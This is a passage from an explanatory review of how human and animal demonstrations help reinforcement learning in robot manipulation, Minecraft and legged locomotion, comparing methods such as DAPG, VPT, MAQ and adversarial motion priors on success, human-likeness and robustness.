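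When a guide meets this condition, the amount of practice the learner needs grows polynomially with the task's length. Without a guide, it can grow exponentially for a learner that explores by taking occasional random actions. In the simplest case, the learner's shortfall is guaranteed to stay within a limit proportional to C/√T, where T is the amount of practice. If a guide reaches the important situations half as often, C doubles, and the same guarantee takes four times as much practice.

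The experiments mostly fit this theory. In one task, a simulated robot arm had to pick up any object from a bin using camera images and a sparse reward. The researchers trained guides to imitate different numbers of successful recordings. For comparison, they ran the same reinforcement learning algorithm without a guide and added the recordings to its store of past experience.

| Successful recordings | Cloned policy alone | Learner with guide | Learner with stored recordings |
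|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19% | 91% | 0% |
| 200 | 23% | 92% | 92% |
| 2,000 | 40% | 93% | 92% |
| 20,000 | 92% | 95% | 93% |

As the number of recordings rose from 20 to 20,000, the cloned policy's success rate almost quintupled, but the learner's final success rate rose by only four percentage points. If the guide had helped mainly by showing a good way of grasping, better guides should have produced much better learners. A guide that succeeded once in five attempts gave the learner enough early successes to improve through practice. The pattern was similar in a harder task, where the arm had to pick up a particular object. Learners with guides succeeded in 52% to 55% of attempts whatever the number of recordings, while the success rate of cloning alone rose from 5% to 48%.

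These experiments don't completely separate the effect of the situations the guide reaches from the effect of its actions, because the algorithm adds the guide's part of each attempt to the learner's training data. The learner could therefore have learned some of the guide's technique. But a guide trained to pick up any object also helped a learner that had to pick up a particular one, though less than a guide trained for that task did. The general guide could demonstrate how to reach and lift objects, but not which one to choose.

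The guide can also be trained on data from earlier reinforcement learning runs instead of human demonstrations, as Uchendu and colleagues did in a set of maze tasks. In one medium-sized maze with 100,000 recorded steps, a learner with a guide scored 87 out of 100. The same algorithm scored 33 when it trained on the recorded steps and then kept practising without a guide.

On a version of the door task with the simulated ADROIT hand, using a guide seemed to hurt performance. With all 100,000 recorded steps, the average score was 50 without a guide and 29 with one, although the score with a guide varied widely between runs. Uchendu and colleagues find that the method helps most when the recordings contain few examples of good actions. When good examples are plentiful, a learner can do better by training on them directly.

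It is less clear whether starting points have to move back gradually. Salimans and Chen considered this vital in *Montezuma's Revenge*. In the grasping tasks, learners finished about as well with random handover points. In the medium-sized maze, however, random handovers lowered the score from 87 to 56. The order may matter more when a task involves a long series of steps that depend on one another.

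Uchendu and colleagues argue that a guide's natural variation gives the learner a broader set of starting points than jumping to exact points in a few recordings. This might prevent the kind of fragility that Salimans and Chen saw. In mazes with random starting places and goals, learners with guides handled unseen combinations of the two better than learners without guides. But a guide can also limit what the learner discovers. Uchendu and colleagues warn that the final policy may inherit the guide's biases, and that a guide that stands still in a maze could make learning slower than random exploration.

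### Far more practice for the reward-only learner

If demonstrations only save time, enough practice should make them unnecessary. Mosbach, Moraw and Behnke (2022), in *Accelerating Interactive Human-like Manipulation Learning with GPU-based Simulation and High-quality Demonstrations*, could test this because they ran 16,384 copies of a simulated robot at once on a graphics processor. Each policy practised for 524 million steps, or about 4,900 robot-hours at 30 steps per second. This is around 50 times what reward-only training needed to learn relocation in the original DAPG study. For most tasks, the simulation took under three hours of real time.

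The robot, an arm with a five-fingered hand, had to open a drawer, open a door, pour the contents of a cup into a bowl and lift an object. Human operators wearing a virtual-reality headset and a force-feedback glove provided 200 demonstrations of each task. The researchers compared behaviour cloning, reward-only training with shaped and with sparse rewards, and a variant of DAPG with the sparse reward.

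| Method | Drawer | Door | Pouring | Lifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 100% | 96% | 76% | 27% |
| Reward-only, shaped reward | 100% | 100% | 98% | 97% |
| Reward-only, sparse reward | 100% | 0% | 48% | 14% |
| DAPG, sparse reward | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With the sparse reward, a very large amount of practice was enough to learn the drawer, which takes a single pull. No run made any progress on the door, where the hand has to turn the handle before pulling, and results on pouring and lifting varied greatly from run to run. With the shaped reward and no demonstrations, reward-only training came within three percentage points of DAPG on every task. The sparse-reward learner lacked a signal to guide its search, which either human demonstrations or hand-written reward terms could supply. This strongly supports the exploration explanation for success rates.

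Demonstrations affected the style of movement in the pouring task. A policy trained only on reward learned to knock the cup over with the palm of the hand so that the contents landed in the bowl. This met the objective but was not pouring in any normal sense. The DAPG policy held the cup and poured as the demonstrators did.

The weight of the imitation term started at 50 and fell by 1% per training round, reaching about 0.002 after 1,000 rounds. The policy kept using the human technique long after the imitation term had lost almost all its weight. Since pouring properly already worked, training put little pressure on the policy to change its method. Extra practice and a shaped reward can make a policy succeed without demonstrations, but neither favours the human technique. A reward that penalised tipping the cup with the palm might have favoured it, so the narrowing explanation remains open.

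Mosbach and colleagues describe the resulting behaviour as both robust and natural. They base the claim of robustness on DAPG's final tests, in which it never failed in 100 attempts for each of at least three training runs per task. These results show that the policies are reliable on their training tasks, but not how well they would perform with a heavier cup or a stiffer door, or whether the policy that knocks the cup over would perform worse.

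### Machine-made demonstrations

Replacing the human demonstrator is another way to isolate human knowledge, and it could also ease a practical problem. According to *A roadmap for AI in robotics* (2025), the main limitation of learning from demonstrations has historically been the need for a person who knows the task well, often for many training sessions.

Two studies compare human and machine-made recordings directly, but both use imitation and related methods that learn from a fixed set of recordings, so the policy never improves by trial and error. These studies can show which recordings are easier to learn from, but further practice might erase the difference, as it did for the grasping policies with weak guides.

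The larger of the two studies, *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021), introduced robomimic, a collection of data and code. For two simulated tasks, lifting a cube and moving a can to a bin, the researchers had recordings from three sources: one skilled operator, six operators of mixed ability, and a reinforcement learning agent. The table gives the success rates of policies trained on each. Behaviour cloning appears twice, in its basic form and with a recurrent network, which remembers earlier steps. BCQ, an offline reinforcement learning method, uses the recorded rewards as well as the actions.

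| Task and data | Cloning | Cloning with memory | BCQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube, machine | 65% | 71% | 91% |
| Cube, skilled operator | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Can, machine | 65% | 69% | 75% |
| Can, skilled operator | 95% | 100% | 89% |
| Can, six operators | 86% | 100% | 63% |

Cloning did much better with human data than with machine data, but this is weak evidence about human strategies because the researchers deliberately made the machine data uneven in quality. They saved copies of the agent throughout its training and recorded 300 attempts by each, which produced a mixture of random, mediocre and expert behaviour, according to the Stanford AI Lab's account of the study. Basic cloning copies the failures along with the successes, while BCQ can use the rewards to favour the better attempts. This probably explains why BCQ did so much better on the machine data.

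Human demonstrations evidently aren't always useful, since results differed as much between people as between people and machines. Policies cloned from 100 demonstrations of the can task by the two least experienced operators succeeded 57% of the time, below the 65% for machine data. With 100 demonstrations from the two most experienced operators, the success rate was 83%.

Human data also differs from machine data because a person's next action may depend on what they did a few seconds ago, while a machine policy usually acts on what it currently observes. People's recordings contained a good deal of usable skill that the simplest form of cloning could not extract. Giving the cloned policy a memory raised its success with the inexperienced operators' data from 57% to 92%, but added only four points with the machine data for the same task.

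The human operators' clearest advantage was that they could do the harder tasks at all. Mandlekar and colleagues also wanted machine-generated recordings of fitting a nut onto a rod, passing a hammer between two arms and assembling a frame to hang a tool, but their reinforcement learning algorithm couldn't solve these tasks even after substantial tuning. People could demonstrate them straight away. This fits the idea that demonstrations help with exploration, since a person can provide the first success that the algorithm fails to find.

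*Working Backwards* (Limoyo, Konar and colleagues, 2023) describes a way for a robot to make good demonstrations without a person or a trained policy. The task was to place plates in a dish rack. The robot started with each plate in the rack, grasped it and lifted it out. It then carried out the movement in reverse while recording its camera images, which gave a demonstration of how to put the plate in. With a compliant arm and touch sensors to check its grip, the robot collected 128 demonstrations without human intervention.

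Policies cloned from these machine-made recordings outperformed policies cloned from kinesthetic teaching, in which a person guides the robot's arm by hand, by about 20% for almost all amounts of data. The human-guided demonstrations were more variable and longer, averaging 42 steps compared with 29. Policies trained on them often set the plate at the wrong angle or had trouble opening the gripper at the right moment. The gripper problem never occurred with the machine-made data, in which the gripper always opened the same way at the end of the movement.

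Much of the advantage may instead have come from small random errors that the robot deliberately added to the first three quarters of each movement. As a result, its recordings covered more situations and included corrections. In a separate test with the same kind of policy, adding these errors raised success from 72% to 88%. They could therefore account for around three quarters of the gap between machine-made and human-guided data. The rest of the gap is too small to establish with 24 attempts per data point.

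Rajeswaran and colleagues disturbed their human demonstrations too, so the same caution applies to DAPG's robustness. The plate experiment is also evidence against a general form of the prior explanation, since human recordings had no advantage over a reversed grasp. The experiment is less relevant to tasks such as hammering, where no simple procedure generates good examples.

### Learning from Minecraft videos before practising

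Human play in *Minecraft*, a game in which players gather materials and craft tools in a world of blocks, includes many behaviors that would be hard to discover by accident. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained an agent to play with the same mouse and keyboard controls as people. Even when the agent is facing a tree, collecting one log takes about 60 consecutive attack actions. A random policy that attacks half the time would succeed with probability (1/2)^60, or about once in a billion billion tries.

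Online videos show a vast amount of human play but not which keys the players pressed. The researchers therefore recorded about 2,000 hours of play by contractors and trained a network to infer each action from the images before and after it. The network identified 90.6% of key presses correctly. They used it to label about 70,000 hours of online video, then trained a policy on the labelled video by behaviour cloning. On its own, this policy could chop down trees and occasionally build a crafting table, but it made only 0.19 tables per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the contractors.

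The agent was then trained with reinforcement learning and had ten minutes per game to work towards a diamond pickaxe. It earned a reward for each item in the sequence, from logs and planks to iron and diamonds. When it started from random behaviour, it earned almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably. When it started from the cloned policy, it got as far as building furnaces but never smelted iron. The best agent had an extra round of cloning on videos of the early game before reinforcement learning. The table compares it with human players who had the same goal.

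| Item obtained within ten minutes | Best agent | Human players |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | over 80% | 57% |
| Diamond | almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

The best agent also needed a KL penalty that kept it close to its starting policy. When the researchers removed the penalty, progress stalled after 100,000 games, and the agent obtained only early items such as logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables. They attribute this to the agent losing later skills, such as using a furnace, while it was learning earlier ones. DAPG's extra gradient term addresses the same problem in the hammer task. A penalty for departing from human behaviour can therefore help with exploration as well as narrow the set of solutions.

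The *Minecraft* results support the exploration explanation, but the effects of exploration and human knowledge are hard to separate here. The agent is rewarded for obtaining an iron ingot, but only the videos show that it must put ore and fuel in a furnace to make one. A scripted player that knew the recipes might have been just as useful, but the researchers did not make that comparison. They do offer some evidence that the content of the starting policy matters. The agent without the extra round of cloning never learned to smelt iron, and they think this was because its initial chance of smelting was too low, even when it had the materials.

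A policy that plays better at first may be a worse starting point for reinforcement learning. The researchers also tried an extra round of cloning on recordings of contractors who had ten minutes to build a basic house. Before reinforcement learning, the resulting policy made 213 times as many crafting tables as the original clone and could craft stone tools, while the policy trained on early-game videos made only 2.5 times as many tables and showed no new skills. But in preliminary experiments, reinforcement learning made more progress when it started from the early-game policy. Perhaps the house-building recordings, which all had the same goal, left the agent with less of the varied behaviour it would need later for mining and smelting.

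## Restricting the policy to human movement segments

The methods described so far use demonstrations to guide training, but most leave the finished policy free to move in any way that earns reward. A stricter approach restricts which movements the policy can make. Guo and colleagues, whose similarity measures and judging test were described earlier, took this approach in Macro Action Quantization (MAQ), which cuts human recordings into short segments, condenses them into a small set of movements, and lets reinforcement learning choose only from that set.

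They tested it on the simulated hand tasks that Rajeswaran and colleagues introduced, with the same 25 recordings per task. The results are directly relevant to the narrowing explanation because some of the agents they compared used demonstrations without the restriction, while others used demonstrations only to impose the restriction.

### How the restriction works

MAQ first slides a window of nine steps along each recording. People took about 451 steps on average to drive in the nail, so one hammer recording gives roughly 443 overlapping segments. Each segment contains nine consecutive joint commands of at least 24 numbers each, or at least 216 numbers in total.

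A neural network called a vector-quantized autoencoder then compresses the segments. Its encoder takes a segment m and the situation s in which the person began it, and turns them into a short code e. The network replaces e with the nearest entry e_k in a codebook, a list of 16 learned codes. Its decoder takes e_k and the situation and tries to reproduce the original segment, giving m̃. Training minimizes

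L = ‖m − m̃‖² + ‖sg[e] − e_k‖² + β · ‖e − sg[e_k]‖²

The first term measures the decoder's error in reproducing the segment. The other two pull the codebook entry and the encoder's output towards each other. Here sg marks the quantity that the update treats as fixed, and β is 0.25. Because the decoder also receives the situation, the same entry can produce a reaching movement when the hand is empty and a swing when it holds the hammer.

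Reinforcement learning starts once the codebook is finished. The policy looks at the situation and picks one of the 16 entries, the decoder turns the entry into nine joint commands, and the hand carries out all nine before the policy chooses again. An attempt of 200 steps therefore takes about 22 choices. Guo and colleagues write the objective as

m* = argmax E[ r_t + γ · r_(t+1) + … + γ⁸ · r_(t+8) ], over segments m in H

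where r_t is the reward at step t, γ is a discount of 0.99 per step, and H is the set of human segments. Taken literally, this counts only the reward within the next nine steps, which would give the policy little reason to pick up a hammer. The learning algorithms they use also estimate the reward that comes later.

The constraint is looser in practice than in the formula because the policy chooses among the decoder's outputs rather than actual recordings. In a situation unlike any in the recordings, the decoder may produce movements a person would not make.

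HiMAQ, a two-level version from 2026, groups segments into 64 fine codes and groups those into 16 coarse ones. The policy picks a fine code, the program looks up the nearest coarse code, and the decoder turns the coarse code into movement. The hand still has at most 16 movements available in any situation, but the average success rate was 61% when the policy chose a fine code and 51% when it chose a coarse code directly. One possible reason is that some movements have more fine codes than others, so the policy tries them more often early in training.

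### A learner that has the demonstrations but is free to ignore them

The most informative comparison is with RLPD (reinforcement learning with prior data), which Ball, Smith and colleagues introduced in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2023). RLPD learns to estimate how much reward will follow each action in each situation, and shifts the policy towards actions with high estimates. Half of every training batch comes from the policy's own practice and half from earlier data, such as human recordings. The learner can use the recordings to find out which situations lead to success, but no part of the training pushes the policy to repeat the person's actions.

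With this freedom, the learner may greatly overestimate the value of an action that neither it nor the person has tried. RLPD limits such errors with layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network so that its estimates can't grow without bound. When Ball and colleagues gave RLPD only 22 human recordings for three of the hand tasks, it did better than earlier methods, but without layer normalization it made no progress on any of the three tasks. They scored these tasks by speed of completion, not by how natural the movement looked.

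Guo and colleagues applied MAQ to RLPD and to two other algorithms, soft actor-critic (SAC) and implicit Q-learning (IQL). SAC, which RLPD builds on, uses no demonstrations. IQL first trains on the recordings alone, then continues with practice. The table gives averages over the four tasks. Similarity is the rescaled dynamic time warping score for situations, on which random movement scores 0.

| Algorithm | Success, free | Success, MAQ | Success, HiMAQ | Similarity, free | Similarity, MAQ | Similarity, HiMAQ |
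|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 19% | 28% | 32% | −0.50 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| IQL | 14% | 39% | 68% | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| RLPD | 68% | 52% | 61% | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.62 |

The demonstrations did not make RLPD's behavior natural. RLPD succeeded far more often than SAC, whose similarity score was well below zero. RLPD's score was higher, but only about the level of a hand moving at random. On the door task, it succeeded 96% of the time with a similarity of −0.06. It pressed the handle with the back of the hand while pulling the door and never grasped the handle.

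The codebook is the only human influence on MAQ with SAC, yet its similarity to the recordings is 0.56, the same as for MAQ with RLPD, which also has demonstrations in its training batches. Adding those demonstrations raised the success rate from 28% to 52%. In these experiments, demonstrations in the training data mainly helped the learner find ways to succeed, as the exploration explanation predicts, while the restriction accounted for most of the resemblance to people.

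Behavior cloning reached a similarity of only 0.16 and succeeded 11% of the time. Although it only imitates, it was less human-like over a whole attempt than a policy that pursued reward with human segments. Compounding errors are a likely cause.

### The price of moving like a person

RLPD lost success on average under the restriction, but the loss was very uneven.

| Task | RLPD | MAQ with RLPD | HiMAQ with RLPD |
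|---|---|---|---|
| Door | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Hammer | 100% | 56% | 62% |
| Pen | 62% | 42% | 64% |
| Relocation | 14% | 17% | 23% |

The loss under HiMAQ comes entirely from the hammering task. On the other three tasks, HiMAQ with RLPD averages 61% and RLPD alone averages 57%, a difference too small to mean much with only three training runs per method.

Guo and colleagues attribute MAQ's lower success rate on the hammer task to its slower pace. The human demonstrators took 451 steps on average, but the simulator stops each attempt after 200. RLPD drives the nail in with a single forceful blow, while the MAQ policy aims and taps several times. When Guo and colleagues extended the limit to 450 steps, MAQ's success rate rose from 56% to 72%. This closes a little over a third of the gap to RLPD, but the estimate is rough because the original 56% had a standard deviation of 37 points between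 runs.

However, the restriction to human movement can't fully explain the 62% success rate on the hammer task under RLPD. HiMAQ with IQL succeeded in 87% of attempts with the same kind of restriction, so movements decoded from human segments can be fast enough for hammering. The lower rate under RLPD may be partly because training didn't find those movements.

Software differences may also have contributed to the fall from 100%. For plain RLPD, Guo and colleagues used the official implementation, which includes layer normalization and a large group of value estimators. They built the MAQ version on different code, a variant of SAC for discrete actions, and describe adding only the half-and-half sampling, so the two agents probably differ in more than the restriction.

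The restriction raised IQL's success rate from 14% to 39% with MAQ and 68% with HiMAQ. Most of the gain with MAQ came from the door task, where success rose from 16% to 93%. Most of the further gain with HiMAQ came from the hammer task, where MAQ had never succeeded. HiMAQ's success on the hammer task depended heavily on the size of the fine codebook, falling from 87% with 64 fine codes to 27% with 32.

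Restricting a weak learner to a short list of sensible movements apparently helps it more than the lost freedom hurts it. RLPD could already find its own solution to the hammer task, so the list helped it less.

### Human strategies or just fewer choices

Restricting the policy to human segments gives it human technique and leaves it far fewer possibilities to explore. Comparing segment lengths helps separate these effects. With RLPD and single-step segments, MAQ had a similarity of 0.46 and a success rate of 25%. With nine-step segments, these rose to 0.56 and 52%. Restricting only individual commands produced most of the resemblance to people. Longer segments mattered more for success, perhaps because choosing whole movements at random moves a hand further than choosing single commands at random.

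An earlier method, AQuaDem, also restricts the policy's choice of single commands. Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Control with Action Quantization from Demonstrations*, trained a network to propose ten candidate commands for each situation. The training loss is small whenever at least one candidate is close to what the person did, so different candidates can represent different habits. Simple cloning often averages them instead. In a grid where the demonstrator first went either up or right, the cloned policy went diagonally, while AQuaDem kept both options.

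On the hand tasks, with ten training runs per method, AQuaDem succeeded much more often on the door, pen and hammer than SAC with demonstrations added to its stored experience. The SAC agents, whose actions were unrestricted, collected more reward on the door, but by slapping the handle and abruptly pulling it back. Dadashi and colleagues judged from videos that AQuaDem's behavior was closer to the demonstrator's. Agents with access to demonstrations did not necessarily move naturally, a pattern that the MAQ results later repeated with a different algorithm.

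They also tried recordings of people playing with objects on a simulated desk with no particular task in mind. When restricted to 30 candidate commands learned from these recordings, an agent outperformed unrestricted SAC. Because the recordings did not demonstrate the tasks, any human knowledge in them was about how to move the robot and handle objects.

But a crude restriction that used no human data was competitive with it. This robot arm has five controls, and allowing each only two values leaves 2⁵ = 32 possible commands. A small set of adequate actions may therefore be enough for success on the desk tasks, whether or not they come from humans. This supports the narrowing explanation for success but provides little evidence about human-likeness, which the researchers did not measure on the desk tasks. The same restriction would not work for the hand, because two values for each of its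 24 joints would leave about 17 million commands.

Guo and colleagues varied the quality of the human recordings, but they did not try a codebook made from machine recordings, which would be the obvious test of whether the human content matters. With a random quarter of the human recordings, MAQ with RLPD opened the door 48% of the time. With the quarter that had earned the least reward, it did so 3% of the time. Both quarters had the same number of recordings, so their content clearly mattered on this task, as the prior explanation predicts. On the hammer task, the lowest-reward quarter did better than the random one, 51% against 23%, and on the pen and relocation tasks there was little difference, so only one task in four supports the prior explanation.

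### What judges and similarity scores can establish

The HiMAQ evaluation repeated the Turing-style test with 22 judges. HiMAQ with RLPD fooled them 43% of the time, MAQ with RLPD 37%, RLPD alone 25% and behavior cloning 24%. Judges guessing at random would be fooled 50% of the time. Each judge saw 24 pairs of videos covering ten agents, or about 53 judgements per agent if the pairs were evenly divided. With so few judgements, the gap between HiMAQ with RLPD and RLPD alone is only just larger than chance would readily produce, and chance could easily produce the gap between HiMAQ and MAQ.

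For each agent and task, the researchers recorded 25 attempts, ranked them by a mixture of success and human-likeness, and drew the video clips from the best five. Treating every agent this way is fair, but it hides failures. An agent that moves the ball successfully in 23% of attempts will have about six successes in 25, enough to fill all five places, so the 43% describes the agent at its best.

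In their conference slides, Guo and colleagues call the MAQ agent "nearly indistinguishable from humans". In their test with 19 judges, MAQ with RLPD fooled people 39% of the time. Their ranking test fits that description better, since judges preferred MAQ with RLPD in 71% of its comparisons and the human recordings in 74% of theirs. But these win rates depend on the competition, and the ranking test included several agents that were easy to beat. When the HiMAQ evaluation compared only human recordings and restricted agents, MAQ with RLPD won 48% of its comparisons and the human recordings won 71%.

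Human recordings aren't a perfect standard either. One of the 22 judges mistook a real person's relocation attempt for a machine's because the hand overshot the target and corrected itself twice. The person was controlling a simulated hand through a glove, which can make anyone's movements look clumsy.

The similarity scores have a more basic weakness. The method assembles a policy from pieces of 22 recordings, so by design the policy will tend to resemble the three test recordings. The scores also depend little on whether the policy completes the task. On the hammer task, MAQ with SAC never drove in the nail but still scored 0.61, close to the 0.68 of MAQ with RLPD.

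The top of the scale is uncertain too. The value of 1 comes from comparing the three test recordings with one another, and the formula appears to include each recording's distance of zero from itself, which would make the standard too strict. Calculated from the distances that Guo and colleagues report, the 22 human training recordings would score about 0.62 on average against the test recordings, the same as HiMAQ with RLPD. By this measure, the restricted agents may already be about as close to the test recordings as other human recordings are. Judges could still tell the agents from humans more often than not, so the measure evidently misses something that people notice.

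### Robustness was not measured

Neither the MAQ nor the HiMAQ experiments changed the physics after training, for example by making the hammer heavier or the door stiffer, and neither tested a policy on a real hand. The relocation task comes closest to an unfamiliar condition because the ball and target move between attempts, and no method in the table above succeeded at it more than 23% of the time. The experiments therefore provide evidence about human-likeness and success under training conditions, but not about robustness in the sense of the original claim.

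Nine-step segments may also not help, because if the hammer slips at the second step, the hand carries out seven more commands before the policy can respond. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that longer segments give smoother human movement, but that choosing again after every step makes the policy most responsive.

Researchers who study imitation without reinforcement learning disagree about how much long movement segments help. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, found that they mainly help policies with little memory, because people's actions depend on what they did earlier. Among policies with enough memory, those that chose a new action after every step did best. *DREAM-Chunk* (2026) describes a policy that can switch movements partway through a segment, and its advantage grew as the researchers added more random error to the actions.

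However, frequent decisions do not guarantee that a policy recovers from errors. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) added small errors to a robot's actions and compared finishing the segment with choosing again. Neither reliably made the errors shrink. Goyal suggests training policies explicitly on the deviations they will have to correct.

Rajeswaran and colleagues' test with balls of different masses and sizes would suit these agents, and a similar test with the hammer would be even more informative. RLPD's single blow and the restricted policies' repeated taps both work with the training hammer. If only the taps kept working with a lighter hammer or a tighter nail, that would be evidence that a human way of moving is also more robust.

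## Walking and running: recorded motion compared with energy costs

A legged robot rewarded only for moving at a requested speed may learn to move in ways no animal does. Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, trained a simulated four-legged robot this way. It matched the requested speeds closely by vibrating its legs and driving its feet hard against the ground. This movement exploited inaccuracies in the simulated physics, and the researchers thought it too violent to try on a real robot. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, trained the same model of robot without penalizing energy use and got a rapid tapping gait that could burn out its motors.

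Simulated human bodies go wrong in other ways. Schumacher, Geijtenbeek and colleagues (2023), in *Natural and Robust Walking using Reinforcement Learning without Demonstrations*, warn that a two-legged model may bend its knees backwards against the joint limit, because this keeps the leg straight with little muscle effort. Models trained to run as fast as possible often crossed their legs and hopped, until the researchers added a penalty for the legs hitting each other.

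All of these gaits earn plenty of reward. To get rid of them, researchers have either rewarded movement that resembles recordings of people or animals, or penalized the policy for the energy or muscle effort it uses. An energy penalty contains no recorded movement, so researchers can use it to test the narrowing explanation.

### Tracking a recorded clip

The most direct way to use a recording is to reward the body for being in the recorded pose at each moment. Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMimic*, trained simulated characters to reproduce motion-capture clips in this way. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *RuN*, use a simple version of such a reward for a humanoid robot:

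r_pose = exp( −0.6 · ‖q − q_ref‖² )

Here q is the robot's current joint angles and q_ref is the angles it should have at that moment. The reward is 1 when every joint matches. If ten joints are each off by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), the reward falls to 0.79, and if each is off by 0.5 radians, it falls to 0.22.

Unlike behaviour cloning, tracking doesn't require recorded actions. Motion capture shows how a person's limbs moved but not which motor commands would move a robot's limbs the same way, so the policy has to learn those commands by trial and error. Peng and colleagues report that their characters learned complex recoveries and adapted to changes in body shape. *DeepMimic* also starts attempts from poses along the clip, as Salimans and Chen did with a recorded game, so the recording makes exploration easier as well as defining the style.

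Tracking becomes awkward when the task calls for something the clip doesn't show. If the clip shows straight walking but the task requires a left turn, the robot loses reward for turning. With many clips, the designer also needs a way to choose which one the robot should follow. Escontrela and colleagues point out that this often requires a separate motion planner and hand-labelled clips.

### A style reward from a classifier

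*AMP* (2021), short for Adversarial Motion Priors, offers a way around both problems. Instead of rewarding a particular pose at a particular time, it rewards movement that looks as if it came from the recordings. A second neural network, the classifier, receives two consecutive states of the body, s and s′, and outputs a score D. Training pushes the score towards 1 for pairs from the recordings and towards −1 for pairs from the policy. Escontrela and colleagues use this loss:

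L = E_data[ (D(s, s′) − 1)² ] + E_policy[ (D(s, s′) + 1)² ] + (w/2) · E_data[ ‖∇D(s, s′)‖² ]

The last term, with w set to 10, penalizes a classifier whose score changes steeply around the recorded data, which can make training unstable. The score then determines the style reward:

r_style = max( 0, 1 − 0.25 · (D(s, s′) − 1)² )

A score of 1 gives the full reward of 1, a score of 0 gives 0.75, and a score of −1 gives 0. The policy maximizes the weighted sum 0.35 · r_task + 0.65 · r_style. The policy and the classifier train together, so as the policy's movements improve, the classifier has to find subtler differences.

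If we ignore the last term of the loss, the ideal classifier gives a movement the score D = (p − q)/(p + q), where p is the movement's share of the recordings and q is its share of the policy's behaviour. A movement that never occurs in the recordings scores −1 and gets no style reward. One that the policy makes exactly as often as the recorded animal scores 0 and gets a style reward of 0.75. If the policy makes it only a ninth as often, the score is 0.8 and the reward 0.99, which encourages the policy to make it more often. The style reward therefore rules out movements that are missing from the recordings, as the narrowing explanation requires, but it also depends on which movements the person or animal used and how often.

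The classifier processes only two moments at a time, so the policy can combine fragments of the recordings in any order and depart from them when the task requires it.

### Four and a half seconds of dog recordings

Escontrela and colleagues applied this method to the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot. They used 4.5 seconds of recordings of a German Shepherd pacing, trotting, cantering and turning on the spot. The experiment tests whether recorded natural motion helps, but it involves no human behaviour.

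The robot had to follow commands for forward speed, sideways speed and turning. The researchers compared the style reward with the task reward alone and with an earlier hand-written reward, whose 13 style terms included penalties for high torque, abrupt changes in action and collisions. They measured efficiency by the cost of transport, which is the robot's mechanical power divided by the product of its weight and speed. A value of 1 means moving the robot one metre forward takes as much work as lifting it one metre. The table gives the cost of transport in simulation.

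| Requested speed | Dog style reward | Hand-written style terms | Task reward only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m/s | 1.07 | 1.54 | 14.03 |
| 0.8 m/s | 0.93 | 1.37 | 8.00 |
| 1.2 m/s | 1.02 | 1.40 | 6.05 |
| 1.6 m/s | 1.12 | 1.41 | 5.18 |

With the dog recordings, the robot used 21% to 32% less energy per unit of distance than with the hand-written terms. It moved 4% to 10% slower than requested, while the policy with only the task reward matched the requested speed most closely at most speeds. On the real robot, the style-reward policy paced at low speed and switched to a canter when the requested speed rose from 1 to 2 metres per second. It also followed a route with sharp turns, at speeds absent from the recordings.

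Escontrela and colleagues attribute the efficiency to dogs having evolved economical gaits over millions of years, which the policy could extract from the data. This is the prior explanation applied to dogs. But neither of the rival rewards penalized mechanical power, and the hand-written one penalized torque only very slightly, so the comparison can't show whether an explicit energy penalty would have worked just as well.

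The evidence for robustness is that the policy transferred from simulation to a real robot. Training had varied the friction, the robot's mass and its motor strength, and had given it random pushes. A policy trained with the hand-written reward could also run on the real robot, and the researchers did not add weight to the robot or roughen the ground to see which policy failed first. The project page for *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions* mentions that the classifier can also learn from "fake" data made by an animator, so the motion does not have to be recorded from an animal.

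### Hand claps rated by 116 people

Energy use is at best an indirect measure of how natural a movement looks. Christen, Stevšić and Hilliges (2019) asked human judges about naturalness in an earlier study, *Demonstration-Guided Deep Reinforcement Learning of Control Policies for Dexterous Human-Robot Interaction*. They trained a simulated robot arm with a five-fingered hand to respond to another hand with a handshake, a clap or a touch of the index fingers. For each interaction, they had five motion-capture recordings of two people performing it.

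Every policy received a reward for reaching the final hand pose from the human recordings, with the correct fingers in contact. Some policies also received an imitation reward for following the recorded path to that pose. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of imitating the path, since both versions used human data for the final pose.

The 116 participants watched 11 pairs of videos, each pair showing one version with the imitation reward and one without, and rated which looked more natural. Scores range from −2, if the version without the reward looked much more natural, to 2, if the version with it did.

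| Interaction | Mean score | Preferred imitation | No difference | Preferred no imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand clap | 1.44 | 94% | 3% | 2% |
| Handshake | 0.26 | 54% | 15% | 31% |
| Finger touch | 0.07 | 25% | 54% | 21% |
| Hand clap, jerky example | 1.00 | 79% | 13% | 8% |
| Handshake, jerky example | −0.64 | 21% | 13% | 66% |

The gain depended on how distinctive the movement before the final pose was. People make a characteristic movement before their hands meet in a clap, but a policy rewarded only for the final pose skips it and moves straight to the pose. A finger touch has little such movement, and most participants saw no difference.

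The imitation reward could make the robot's hand move jerkily when it started far from any recorded path. Christen and colleagues deliberately included two such cases, a handshake and a clap. Most participants preferred the smooth handshake without imitation to the jerky one with it, but most also preferred the jerky clap with imitation to the direct one without it.

The imitation reward did not significantly change how often the policies succeeded, so it evidently helped little with exploration. The policies also coped well when the target hand was rotated or moving, neither of which had occurred in training, but the researchers did not compare policies trained with and without imitation in these tests. The study is therefore good evidence that human recordings can make movements look more natural, at least in simulation, but it provides no evidence that they make policies more robust.

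### Muscle effort and pain instead of recordings

Schumacher and colleagues argue that relying heavily on demonstrations "often results in brittle policies" and makes it harder to learn new behaviours. They instead trained models of the human body to walk using only objectives that a living creature might plausibly have: keep moving without falling, save effort and avoid pain.

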